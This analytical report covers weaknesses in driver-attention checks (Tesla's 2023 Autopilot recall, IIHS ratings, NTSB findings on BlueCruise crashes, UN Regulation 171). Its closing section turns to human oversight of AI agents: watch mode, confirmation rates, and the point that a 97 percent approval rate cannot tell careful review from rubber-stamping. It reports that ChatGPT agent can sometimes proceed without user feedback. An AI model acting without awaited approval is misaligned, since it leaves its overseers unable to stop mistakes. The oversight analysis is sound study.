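NHTSA objected to the combination of Autopilot's prompts and its capability, not to the prompts alone. After requesting information from twelve other carmakers and testing some of their cars, the agency called Tesla "an industry outlier" for pairing a weak check on drivers with a system that was easy to switch on and did a lot for them. The same prompts might be adequate in a car that drifted enough to keep its driver busy.

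Autopilot differed from the rival systems that NHTSA tested in how it responded to a driver's steering. It resisted a driver who tried to adjust the car's position, and if the driver persisted, Autosteer switched off. The rival systems allowed the adjustment and then resumed by themselves. A driver who loses steering assistance after every small correction has a reason to stop making corrections, which would remove some of the physical involvement that a hands-on rule is supposed to encourage. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", since rivals used words such as "assist" that implied shared work.

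NHTSA's summary doesn't name or score those rivals, but IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates 14 systems. Teammate in the Lexus LS was rated acceptable. GM's Super Cruise and Nissan's hands-on ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link were rated marginal. The other 11, including Nissan's hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0 and both of Tesla's systems, were rated poor.

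| What IIHS looked for | Main requirements | Systems that met them all |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver monitoring** | Detect a covered camera or face, a downward gaze, and hands that are off the wheel or not ready to take it | None, though Ford's two came very close |
| **Attention reminders** | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown before 20 | Lexus Teammate, both Ford systems, Super Cruise |
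| **Emergency procedures** | A slowdown within 35 seconds, a call for help and a lockout for the rest of the drive | Super Cruise |
| **Safety features** | No operation without seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention | Lexus Teammate, ProPILOT Assist 2.0, Super Cruise |

IIHS also scored how far each system kept the driver involved, for instance by leaving lane changes to the driver. More systems did well on this than on any other measure. However, Super Cruise, like Autopilot, switched off lane centring when the driver steered.

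The overall grades don't rank attention checks well. Ford's systems met every requirement for reminders and almost every one for monitoring, but were still rated poor overall. Tesla's Full Self-Driving scored close to the best on reminders, with software that predated the recall. A system could also lose marks for working with a seat belt undone, which is a fair criticism but has little to do with whether the driver is watching the road.

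IIHS staff tested the cars by covering the camera, looking down or holding a foam block the size of a phone, and recorded what each car did. These tests show how a car responds to an inattentive driver, but not whether owners of the better-rated cars pay more attention. BMW addressed the second question when it told Krisher (2024), in *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test*, that its own tests had found no clear advantage in turning on the driver-monitoring camera in its hands-on system. Ford also disagreed with the findings, but said it would consider them in future updates.

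IIHS president David Harkey told Krisher that the ratings were meant to fill a "regulatory void" left by NHTSA. Carmakers often change their designs to earn better IIHS ratings, so these ratings could lead to better safeguards, but IIHS does not appear to have published a second round. Its main safety awards do not take the safeguard ratings into account. The redesigned 2026 Tesla Model Y earned one of those awards, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, on criteria that did not include how well the car checks that its driver is watching the road.

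## The 2023 recall of Autopilot's attention check

By late 2023 NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot, which was in about two million cars on the road, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The agency usually handles such a problem through a recall, in which the manufacturer reports a safety defect and repairs it free of charge. Tesla could send new software to the cars over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage for this recall. That made the repair quick to deliver, but it also meant that drivers could switch part of it off and that Tesla could keep adjusting it.

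### What Tesla agreed to fix

NHTSA and Tesla met several times between 16 October and 4 December 2023 to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions and the software changes Tesla proposed in response. Tesla decided on a recall on 5 December and filed it on 12 December as recall 23V-838. It covered 2,031,220 vehicles, some built as early as October 2012, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect.

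Tesla described the defect cautiously, writing that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". "Controls" here means the checks and alerts that are supposed to keep the driver supervising. Tesla listed three kinds of misuse that could lead to a collision: drivers might be unprepared to intervene, fail to notice that Autosteer was off, or fail to notice that they were using it where it worked less well.

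Tesla also said that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars "in the interest of resolving" the investigation. A company that fixes something without agreeing that it was broken has little reason to commit to a measurable result. Tesla promised additional controls and alerts to "further encourage" drivers to do their job, but it did not say how much more attentive drivers should become or how to measure the change.

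Owner complaints were a poor guide to this defect. Tesla found only nine warranty claims, received over more than two years, that might relate to it, whereas NHTSA had counted 467 relevant crashes. Owners will ask for a repair if the steering rattles, but few report that the car does too little to check that they are watching the road.

### The five parts of the remedy

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, lists five parts and the problem each was meant to address.

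| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| **Mode confusion:** a driver cancels Autosteer by accident and does not realize it, because cruise control keeps the car moving | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this option on, an accidental steering override cancels cruise control as well, so the car slows noticeably |
| **Use off the highway:** drivers can engage Autopilot on roads it was not designed for | Stricter attention requirements as the car approaches traffic controls, such as traffic lights, on those roads |
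| **Early inattention:** drivers stop supervising as soon as they engage Autopilot | Closer monitoring in the moments after engagement |
| **Later inattention:** drivers stop supervising during the drive | A one-week suspension after three or five lockouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| **Weak alerts:** the messages are too small and too far from the driver's line of sight | Larger text, placed higher on the centre screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

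Of the recall's changes, the single-pull option most closely matches a known type of crash, the 111 that involved accidental switch-offs. A driver can feel the car slowing down without looking at a screen, so the slowing is harder to miss than the message it replaces. The driver will usually still have only a few seconds to react.

The second part does not remove the problem it addresses, because drivers could still engage Autosteer off the highway after the recall. *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla's page for owners, says that neither the recall nor its remedy disables the feature. Tesla could have restricted Autosteer to certain roads, as GM and Ford do with hands-free driving, though careful drivers would have lost the use of it elsewhere. Stricter checks near traffic lights also do not cover other hazards of ordinary roads. In March 2023, a Model Y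 travelling at highway speed in North Carolina seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the child or made the collision less severe.

A driver gets a strike when an alert escalates or when inattention warnings become frequent, although NHTSA notes that other conditions may apply. Three strikes lead to a lockout, which Tesla calls a strikeout, and three or five lockouts lead to a one-week suspension from Autopilot. A driver would therefore need at least nine or 15 strikes to be suspended. This spares people who have an occasional lapse, but it also allows a good deal of inattentive driving before the suspension.

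This design, like the 2025 revision of the UN rules, counts frequent warnings as well as escalations, so it can penalize a driver who responds to every prompt in time.

Moving the alerts higher on the screen should help a driver who is looking near the screen, but it will help less if the driver is looking at a phone in their lap.

No item on NHTSA's list changes what a driver must do to answer a prompt, and none directly addresses the 145 crashes in which a car lost traction.

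### Twenty crashes in repaired cars

On 25 April 2024, 135 days after Tesla's filing, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened recall query RQ24009 to find out whether the remedy worked. The opening summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), cites the agency's preliminary test results and crashes in cars that already had the new software.

There were 20 such crashes, with no reported injuries or deaths. NHTSA sorted them into the three types it had used before the recall.

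| Type of crash | Before the recall | In repaired cars |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost its grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| **Total** | **467** | **20** |

The proportions are almost identical, as they would be if the remedy had done nothing or had reduced all three types equally. With only 20 crashes, a real change in the mix could easily go unnoticed.

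The total of 20 crashes also doesn't establish whether the remedy reduced the problem, only that it didn't eliminate it. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. At that rate there would have been about 80 in the four and a half months after the recall. The 20 are far fewer, but they come from a preliminary count and exclude any crashes in cars that had not yet received the software. A fair comparison would use crashes per mile on Autopilot with and without the remedy, and NHTSA has not published those rates.

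A laboratory test casts more doubt on the remedy. NHTSA's vehicle test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference between cars with the old and new software in when warnings began. A car with its camera covered has to rely on the steering wheel. Some of the recalled cars have no cabin camera, so their drivers may have had no earlier warning either. The test was preliminary and measured only when warnings began, so it does not show whether the remedy helped when the camera had a clear view, or whether the threat of suspension changed drivers' behaviour.

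NHTSA was also concerned that the remedy might not last. On cars already on the road, the single-pull option was off until the owner turned it on in a menu. Drivers could turn it off again just as easily, and the test centre found that they could change the setting while driving.

Tesla may have made the setting optional because a driver who overrides Autosteer on purpose, perhaps to steer around a pothole, may want cruise control to stay on. An unexpected slowdown could also surprise the driver behind. But drivers who already think about safety are the most likely to look for the setting and turn it on, and those who confuse the two modes are unlikely to know they need it.

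Tesla itself then changed another part of the remedy, the closer monitoring that follows engagement. It adjusted the monitoring's sensitivity (how readily the software reacts) and sample window (how long a stretch of driving it considers). NHTSA did not say whether the change made the check stricter or more lenient. Tesla may have been trying to reduce false alarms, which would be a good reason for the change.

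Such an adjustment can still undo a repair without removing any feature. Suppose a car prompts its driver after five seconds without a hand on the wheel, and the driver lets go for eight seconds at a time. The driver gets a prompt every time. If the carmaker lengthens the delay to ten seconds, the driver gets none, although the car still has the feature named in the recall.

NHTSA's last concern was that Tesla had released two related updates outside the recall, and the agency wanted to know why. One was meant to reduce crashes in which cars skidded on water, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in lanes where traffic must turn. The extra updates also make the recall remedy harder to judge, because if crashes fall after several changes at once, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

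Phil Koopman, who studies automated-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had clearly tried "the least possible remedy" to see what it could get away with. He expected other carmakers to do the same if NHTSA did not respond forcefully. Koopman was guessing at Tesla's motives, but the covered-camera test and the optional setting support his complaint about the remedy.

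### Installed on 99 percent of cars

The repair was a success by the standard that recall reports use, the share of vehicles remedied. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had remedied 1,821,966 vehicles, about 90 percent of the total, by its first report in May 2024, and 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent, by January 2026.

Those figures count cars that have the software. Tesla told owners of newer cars with a cabin camera that a car running version 2023.44.30 or later "has been remedied" and that they didn't need to do anything more. Yet the single-pull option, one of the five parts, would still be off in a car that was already on the road when it received the software, so Tesla could count a car as repaired with that part inactive.

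When a mechanic replaces a weak bolt with a stronger one, the installation is often decent evidence that the defect is fixed. Installing an updated attention check is weaker evidence, because the check works only if the driver responds as intended. Drivers may ignore a larger message, learn the timing of a stricter prompt or turn off a new setting.

A recall fix can be installed on every affected car and still fail, even when no driver is involved. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled its cars because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. It had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after that date. The agency opened a recall query into the fix in November 2026. Waymo's failures were easier to recognize than a driver's inattention, because a car either stops for the bus or doesn't.

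### A query without a public answer

NHTSA sent Tesla a letter in May 2024 with 17 requests. Among other things, the agency asked whether Tesla had predicted a percentage reduction in crashes for each of the five parts of the remedy, and how it had tested each part's design with people. It also asked for weekly counts of warnings, strikes, lockouts and suspensions, the number of cars with the single-pull option on, and the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy.

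In one request, NHTSA asked Tesla which jobs in the development of Autopilot involved human factors (the study of how people use machines), how many people held those jobs, and whether any of the jobs no longer existed.

Tesla's answers are not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) explains that there is no public version of the first response, sent on 1 July 2024, because Tesla asked the agency to keep all of it confidential. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) gave Tesla until 28 August to answer the questions about the five parts because the agency had changed its document upload system. NHTSA then allowed another week for the attachments to one answer.

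As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA does not appear to have closed it or published a finding. It has neither said publicly that the remedy works nor required a stronger one. Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal crash records limit what the public can learn from them. Outsiders have little other evidence, but three more deaths would not by themselves show that the recall had failed, particularly when the reports do not separate Autopilot from FSD.

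### What a reviewer should require

A reviewer should first ask the company to state what the repair is supposed to achieve. "Further encourage" is not a usable target, because any change could meet it. A usable target might be that, with the camera covered and no hand on the wheel, the first prompt comes within ten seconds on every model, or that drivers spend a third less time in long glances away from the road. NHTSA asked Tesla for predictions only after Tesla had begun installing the remedy. It would have been better to agree on a number during the seven weeks they spent discussing the proposed software before the recall.

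The company should then test the old and new software under the same conditions. The covered-camera comparison is a good model because it is cheap and doesn't require any crashes. Tesla could have run it before releasing the update. A fuller test would also cover the camera in sunlight and darkness, a hand resting still on the wheel, and a driver who answers every prompt without looking up. Passing would not prove that the repair prevents crashes, but a repair that makes no detectable difference in the test is unlikely to make much difference on the road.

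Evidence from the road needs more careful interpretation because Tesla sent the remedy first to newer cars with cabin cameras, and owners chose when to install it. Cars that got it early therefore differed from the rest in their hardware and perhaps in how careful their owners were. Tesla could have avoided this problem by delivering the remedy in random order among similar cars. Delivery took months anyway, so randomizing the order would not have made the average owner wait longer.

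A setting that is part of a safety repair should be on by default in every car, including cars that receive it as an update. There may be good reasons to let drivers change it, but they should have to park first, and the company should report how many change it. Otherwise, a reviewer who counts only installations wouldn't notice if half the drivers had switched it off.

Finally, the company should give notice before it changes a threshold, a time limit or anything else that determines when the check responds. NHTSA asked Tesla for a list of relevant changes since July 2023 and any planned for the next 120 days, and a reviewer could require such disclosures on an ongoing basis. The company should also rerun the original test and include the results with the notice, so that a reduction in false alarms does not conceal an increase in misses. It could release urgent fixes immediately and send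 the test results within days.

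## Replacing hands-on prompts with cameras

In 2024, while NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had fixed Autopilot's attention check, Tesla was replacing much of the equivalent check in FSD (Supervised). The company had begun using the cabin camera to warn inattentive drivers in 2021 but had kept the hands-on prompts. Version 12.4, released that year, made the camera the main check and removed most of the hands-on prompts as long as the camera could see the driver's eyes. If something blocked the camera's view, the car again prompted the driver to apply force to the wheel.

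Camera checks are more accurate than hands-on prompts, and they require a more useful response than a tug on the wheel. Drivers clear the warnings by looking at the road, which they should be doing anyway.

Tesla loosened the camera check in 2025. That December, Elon Musk said on X that the current version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic, although nearly every US state bans texting while driving. One argument for leniency is that a driver who cannot text with the system on may switch it off and text while driving manually, which is probably worse. Another is that a glance at a phone is less dangerous in a traffic jam than at 70 mph.

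But a check that becomes less strict when the traffic looks safe depends on the car's own assessment of the traffic, and the driver is there to catch mistakes in that assessment. A stopped truck that the car fails to detect will not trigger a demand for the driver's attention.

In September 2026 Tesla began using the camera to decide when the car should take over. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*, reports that version 14.3.9 can take control from a manual driver to avoid a collision. Tesla's release note, reposted by the forum user eastexsteve (2026) in *Tesla's latest software update is a biggie*, lists two more triggers. The car can switch FSD (Supervised) on and continue driving if it detects that the driver is not attentive enough, for example because they are reaching towards the back seat, or if the driver may have switched the system off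 by accident.

This does the opposite of a lockout, which takes the automation away from an inattentive driver. It makes sense as a backup, because a person who is driving manually and looking at the back seat has nobody else to steer. It also addresses the kind of accidental switch-off that NHTSA found in 111 Autopilot crashes. But FSD (Supervised) then needs a driver who is watching the road, and the car switched it on because the driver wasn't. Its safety depends largely on how quickly the car gets the driver to look at the road again.

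### Two crashes with BlueCruise on

Ford's BlueCruise combined a driver-monitoring camera with hands-free driving before Tesla did, and its crashes show how a camera check can fail. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two of them, which killed three people in early 2024. In each, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night while traveling at more than 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the Mach-E braked or steered before impact.

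The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February. The Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. The second happened eight days later in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Ford hit one of two stopped cars and pushed it into the other, and both of their drivers died. In both cases a vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstruction moments earlier, much as in the Volvo track test.

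Ford had designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and Ford worried that this would make the car brake suddenly for no reason. Automatic emergency braking was still on, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to recognise a stationary car confidently in these conditions. The driver was therefore the only reliable safeguard, but the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

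### How a glance reset the timer

BlueCruise's camera software sorts the driver's gaze into zones and counts only the windscreen as the road. A timer starts when the driver's eyes leave that zone. After five seconds the car gives a warning, usually a message with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually brakes. But the timer normally reset as soon as the software detected a glance at the windscreen, even one of only 0.2 seconds.

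The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The NTSB recovered a record of where he looked in the last five seconds. The two right-hand columns below follow from that record and the reset rule. The timer may have started slightly before the record did.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Ford's timer | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
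| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | Reaches at least 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | Resets to 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | Reaches 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | Resets to 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | Reaches 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | Resets to 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second in five, while the car travelled about 167 metres. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning.

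A shorter time limit would not have changed this. His longest recorded look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, within the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for in-car screens and that Mütze wanted for UN Regulation 171. The problem was the reset, which in principle would let a driver look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat the cycle indefinitely, watching the road 4 percent of the time without ever getting a warning. That is hardly better than the hypothetical driver who looked up only to answer a wheel prompt.

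The driver had already received eyes-off-road warnings 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each after at least five seconds of looking away. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems slightly too high, because most of the glance that triggered the first warning came before the 30 seconds began, but the records still support at least ten seconds. He evidently looked up after the second warning and then looked back at the screen. Earlier in the trip, he had responded to two hands-on requests, each within two seconds.

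A better rule would add up the time spent looking away and require a longer look at the road to reset the count. Euro NCAP's protocol, which the NTSB cites as a model, requires a car to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds in any 30. Only a look at the road lasting two seconds resets the count, so none of the San Antonio driver's last three looks would have reset it.

Even under this rule, if a driver kept looking away for four seconds in every five, as he did at the end, the count would take about 12.5 seconds to reach ten. At his speed, the car would have travelled more than 400 metres in that time. Whether the rule would have produced an extra warning before this crash depends on whether he looked at the road for two seconds at some point between the two earlier warnings, and the published record does not settle that.

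A running total could also produce new false alarms. Ford counts drivers as attentive only when they look toward the windscreen, so a careful driver who often checks the mirrors and side windows would build up time counted as looking away. The software would have to treat those looks differently from looks at a screen or a phone.

Ford could probably have required a longer look without new hardware, because its software already required one to reset the timer if the driver was looking far from the road, such as at the floor, when a warning came. UN Regulation 171 sets the same 0.2-second minimum for ending an eyes-on request, although its 2025 revision requires a new request if the driver quickly looks away again.

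### A phone in line with the road

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera software recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. An image from two seconds before impact shows her sitting upright with both eyes open. It also shows part of a rectangular object in her hand.

Investigators suspected that she had been looking at a phone. They put another driver in the same model of car, matched his posture to the one in the image, and asked him to look at a series of markers and then at a phone in his line of sight to the road. Each time he looked at the phone, the software classified his gaze as on the windscreen. When he looked at markers just below the windscreen, it nearly always correctly classified his gaze as off the road.

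So the software estimated the direction of his gaze quite well, but it was wrong about what he was looking at. A phone half a metre away and a stopped car 100 metres away can lie along the same line from the driver's eyes. The camera faced the driver and could not capture what was in front of the windscreen, so the software treated anyone looking in that direction as looking at the road.

More precise eye tracking would not fix this, because the driver's gaze has the same direction in both cases. The car needs other evidence, such as a view of the phone itself. That may be achievable, since the camera captured part of the object in the driver's hand, and Euro NCAP's protocol includes detecting a phone held high, near the driver's view of the road.

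The NTSB concluded from the test only that the driver could have used her phone without getting a warning. The test does not prove that she was reading it at the moment of impact. She had also been drinking, possibly in combination with cannabis, and was driving about 27 mph over the limit. The board listed alcohol first among the causes. Even if the system had detected the phone, an impaired person would still have been supervising the car, and Ford's camera system was not designed to detect impairment.

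### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB recommended that Ford change the driver monitoring in its new vehicles so that it would:

- warn drivers about short distractions that add up over a longer period;
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight;
- give its first and later warnings through more than one sense, such as sight and sound, at intervals that minimise the time spent looking away.

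It asked NHTSA to require the same three abilities in every new Level 2 car. It also wanted Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to restrict speeding. BlueCruise's speed-limit feature was optional, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit.

The NTSB also recommended to NHTSA that new Level 2 cars record what the automation and driver monitoring were doing before a crash, and that they notify the manufacturer when a reportable crash occurs. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when its staff read a post by the driver on an owners' forum. NHTSA had planned to consider wider recording requirements but dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB classified NHTSA's response to the new recording recommendation as unacceptable on the same day it issued the recommendation.

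The recommendations on monitoring identify the right faults but give no numbers. "Minimise" is nearly as hard to test as Tesla's promise to "further encourage" attention. NHTSA could start from Euro NCAP's figures, which are a warning after three seconds of looking away or after repeated glances totalling ten seconds in 30, and two seconds to reset. The recommendations to Ford also cover only new vehicles, so cars already on the road would keep the old reset rule unless Ford chose to update them.

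In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International. NHTSA told the board in 2025 that SAE had shown little interest and that the agency had the expertise to write standards by itself. NHTSA has presented some early research but has not issued a standard.

The European Union has gone further, requiring distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Mütze complained that the rules require cars to detect long looks at the driver's lap or feet but not at the dashboard, where the screen usually is. A car that met only that minimum could have missed the San Antonio driver's distraction. UN Regulation 171 is stricter, partly because ETSC persuaded its drafters that looking at the dashboard should not count as watching the road.

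### A face is not a driver

Electrek reported in 2026 that figurines sold in China could pass as attentive drivers in front of a car's cabin camera.

A monitoring camera can make this mistake because it uses shape and angle to find a face and work out where it is pointing, so a lifeless object with the right shape can pass. A figurine may pass more consistently than a person because its face stays pointed in the same direction.

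A carmaker can add software that checks for signs of life over time, such as blinking, shifting in the seat and looking around the road. The 2025 revision of UN Regulation 171 includes a rule against fixed stares. The rule is aimed at daydreaming, but it should also make a motionless face less useful for fooling the camera. Any such test must allow for attentive drivers who sit very still or whose eyes are hard to see.

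A test that the face belongs to a living person can't show whether that person is watching. The San Antonio driver would have passed any such test. A stronger check would compare the driver's eye movements with events outside the car, for instance by recording whether the eyes ever turn towards a merging car. It would have to cover many such events, because a good driver may notice a merging car out of the corner of an eye.

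Lambert's *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, playing games and watching television while the car drives. The videos can't show how common this is, because people post the attempts that succeed. But they do show that some drivers still defeat the check after the move from a wheel sensor to a camera.

### The case for and against hands-free driving

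Tesla and many owners say that a camera measures attention better than a wheel sensor and annoys drivers less. Both claims are reasonable. Although the NTSB has criticized Ford, it says that monitoring the driver's gaze as well as the wheel is better than monitoring the wheel alone.

Comfort is a less certain sign of quality, because a system that misses inattentive drivers also gives few alerts. The San Antonio driver's car gave him none in the last eight seconds before the crash.

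ETSC objects that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) sets out the full argument. Because a Level 2 driver remains responsible, regulators accept a system that cannot handle every situation, so the driver has to supervise it. People do this badly, so carmakers install a camera to monitor the driver, but the camera can only check where the driver's eyes are pointing.

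Mütze also discusses a study of Autopilot users that suggested they stayed attentive because the system made mistakes often enough to keep them involved. If that is right, every improvement to the system weakens the driver's reason to watch it, and regulators can't sensibly require regular mistakes to keep drivers attentive. Mütze concludes that governments should prohibit hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself in Level 2 cars until scientists agree that they are safe. He makes an exception for emergency functions, such as steering an unresponsive driver's car to a safe stop.

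Mütze also thinks the division of responsibility is unfair. To an ordinary driver, a Level 2 car that steers, brakes and changes lanes on a motorway feels much like a Level 3 car. But the driver of the Level 2 car, who has had no training in supervising it, is responsible for its mistakes even though it does nearly all the driving. He would rather see the effort go into Level 3 systems.

This is a strong argument against Level 2 in general, but a weaker one for keeping hands on the wheel, because a hand on the wheel doesn't show that a driver's mind is on the road either. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel also made little difference to crashes in the Volvo experiments.

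The two sides are partly answering different questions. It is fairly settled that a camera should replace the wheel sensor as the main test of attention. Whether drivers should also have to hold the wheel depends on whether holding it helps them act in time, and the evidence on that is limited and mixed. A carmaker can require both, as the original UN Regulation 171 did.

Sharing the steering with drivers can also keep them involved without more prompts. Both Ford drivers could have made small steering corrections without switching BlueCruise off, and the NTSB cites research in which this kind of shared steering improved drivers' engagement. But neither driver was making such corrections just before crashing. Sharing the steering is voluntary in a hands-free car, so it helps least with drivers who have already stopped paying attention.

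### The 2026 amendments to UN Regulation 171

Governments have meanwhile moved towards hands-free driving. The revision of UN Regulation 171 that took effect on 26 September 2025 let cars suspend hands-on requests on motorways. The next revision, the 02 series of amendments, lets cars do more without asking the driver.

ETSC reports that the new rules let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation on all types of road, including city streets, but that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel except on motorways.

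When the car can begin a manoeuvre without waiting for confirmation, a driver's silence in effect counts as agreement rather than refusal. Asking for confirmation may add little if drivers confirm every proposal by habit, but it does tell them what the car is about to do. Without that request, they depend on the car to announce the manoeuvre early enough for them to check the next lane and intervene.

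According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the amendments also add stricter monitoring and warnings for disengaged drivers, physical tests, and a duty on manufacturers to monitor their systems in use and report safety-critical events to the authorities. The reporting duty could eventually supply the evidence that China's representative asked for in January 2026. It also partly addresses ETSC's complaint that Europe is "driving blind" because no central EU agency monitors crashes involving these systems, although ETSC wants an independent body to investigate the crashes.

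Norway's representative welcomed the stricter monitoring but was concerned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car could bring these assistance systems too close to automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that the same UN forum has adopted a separate regulation under which an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A Level 2 system can fall short of that standard because the driver is supposed to make up the difference. It becomes harder for drivers to remember which kind of system they are using as the two grow more alike in everyday use.

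A system's name can add to the confusion. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla now calls its system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany objected that the old name was misleading. Tesla still calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

Norway could not block the amendments alone, because the forum decides such proposals by a qualified majority, according to a Council of the EU document. Governments adopted them in June 2026, but as of early December they do not appear to be in force. An amendment takes effect unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months of being notified by the UN (European Commission, 2025). A status report of 17 November, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), gives 28 January 2027 as the likely date for most pending amendments to take effect, and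 these probably follow the same timetable.

A further proposal would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads, at up to 130 km/h. The draft definition, according to GlobalAutoRegs, includes at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between opposing traffic, and no crossings or junctions at road level. At a meeting in May 2026, China's expert said the concept did not fit the country's road classification, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. The committee sent the proposal on for a vote in November.

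## How people answer AI agents' requests for approval

Developers of AI agents face many of the same choices as carmakers, including how often to ask for confirmation and what to do if nobody answers. Their job is easier in one respect, because an agent drafting an email can usually stop and wait, unlike a car at 70 mph. But a hands-on prompt always calls for the same response, whereas an agent's requests may each concern a different action, so a person must read each one to answer it well.

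### Four forms of approval

Agents ask for approval in four main ways:

- Action approval: the agent pauses before a single step, such as running a command or sending a message, and the person allows or denies it.
- Plan approval: the agent sets out what it intends to do, and the person accepts or rejects the plan before the work starts.
- Checkpoints: the agent stops at intervals during a long task so that the person can check the work so far and let it continue.
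- Watch mode: the agent works only while the person appears to be watching.

Approving requests is only one way people supervise agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers also set limits before handing over a task, watch the agent as it works and review the results.

Watch mode is the closest of the four to a driver-monitoring system. OpenAI introduced it in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. The *Operator System Card* (2025) says that Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page on sites where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as email services. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published that July, describes a similar rule for Operator's successor. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, watch mode stayed on for the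 rest of the task. OpenAI said it might revisit the rule, and has since marked its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated.

Like force on a steering wheel, activity on a page is only a proxy for attention.

OpenAI also trained both agents to ask before finalizing actions such as purchases and emails. Operator asked in 92 percent of the test cases that called for a confirmation. ChatGPT agent asked in 91 percent, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in at least 99.9 percent of the most critical cases, such as financial transactions.

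These figures measure how often the agent asks for approval, but they don't measure how well people answer. In a trial of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, Operator made 13 mistakes, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90 percent. This estimate seems to assume that users catch almost every mistake they are shown. If the agent asks before 92 percent of risky actions, cutting the risk by 90 percent would require users to catch about 98 percent of the mistakes it shows them.

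A developer must also decide what the agent should do when the user doesn't respond. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that the agent can sometimes proceed without feedback from the user. That may be sensible when choosing between two similar hotels, but it would defeat the purpose of asking before a payment.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared checkpoints during a task with the common practice of checking only at the end. They built a model that places each checkpoint by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error later and redo the work. Forty-eight people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes under both arrangements. Checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.5 percent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Frequent checks saved time because the agents of that period failed often, so a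 more reliable agent should stop for checks less often.

### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Anthropic, another AI company, has published the most detailed figures on action approval, drawn from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent.

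Anthropic suggests that such a high approval rate means many users are approving by reflex. It might, but the rate would also be high if most of the requests deserve approval, as they probably do. Suppose two people review 1,000 requests from an agent, 30 of which are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and judges perfectly | 970 of 970 | 0 of 30 | 97% |
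| Reads nothing and rejects 3 percent at random | 941 of 970 | 29 of 30 | 97% |

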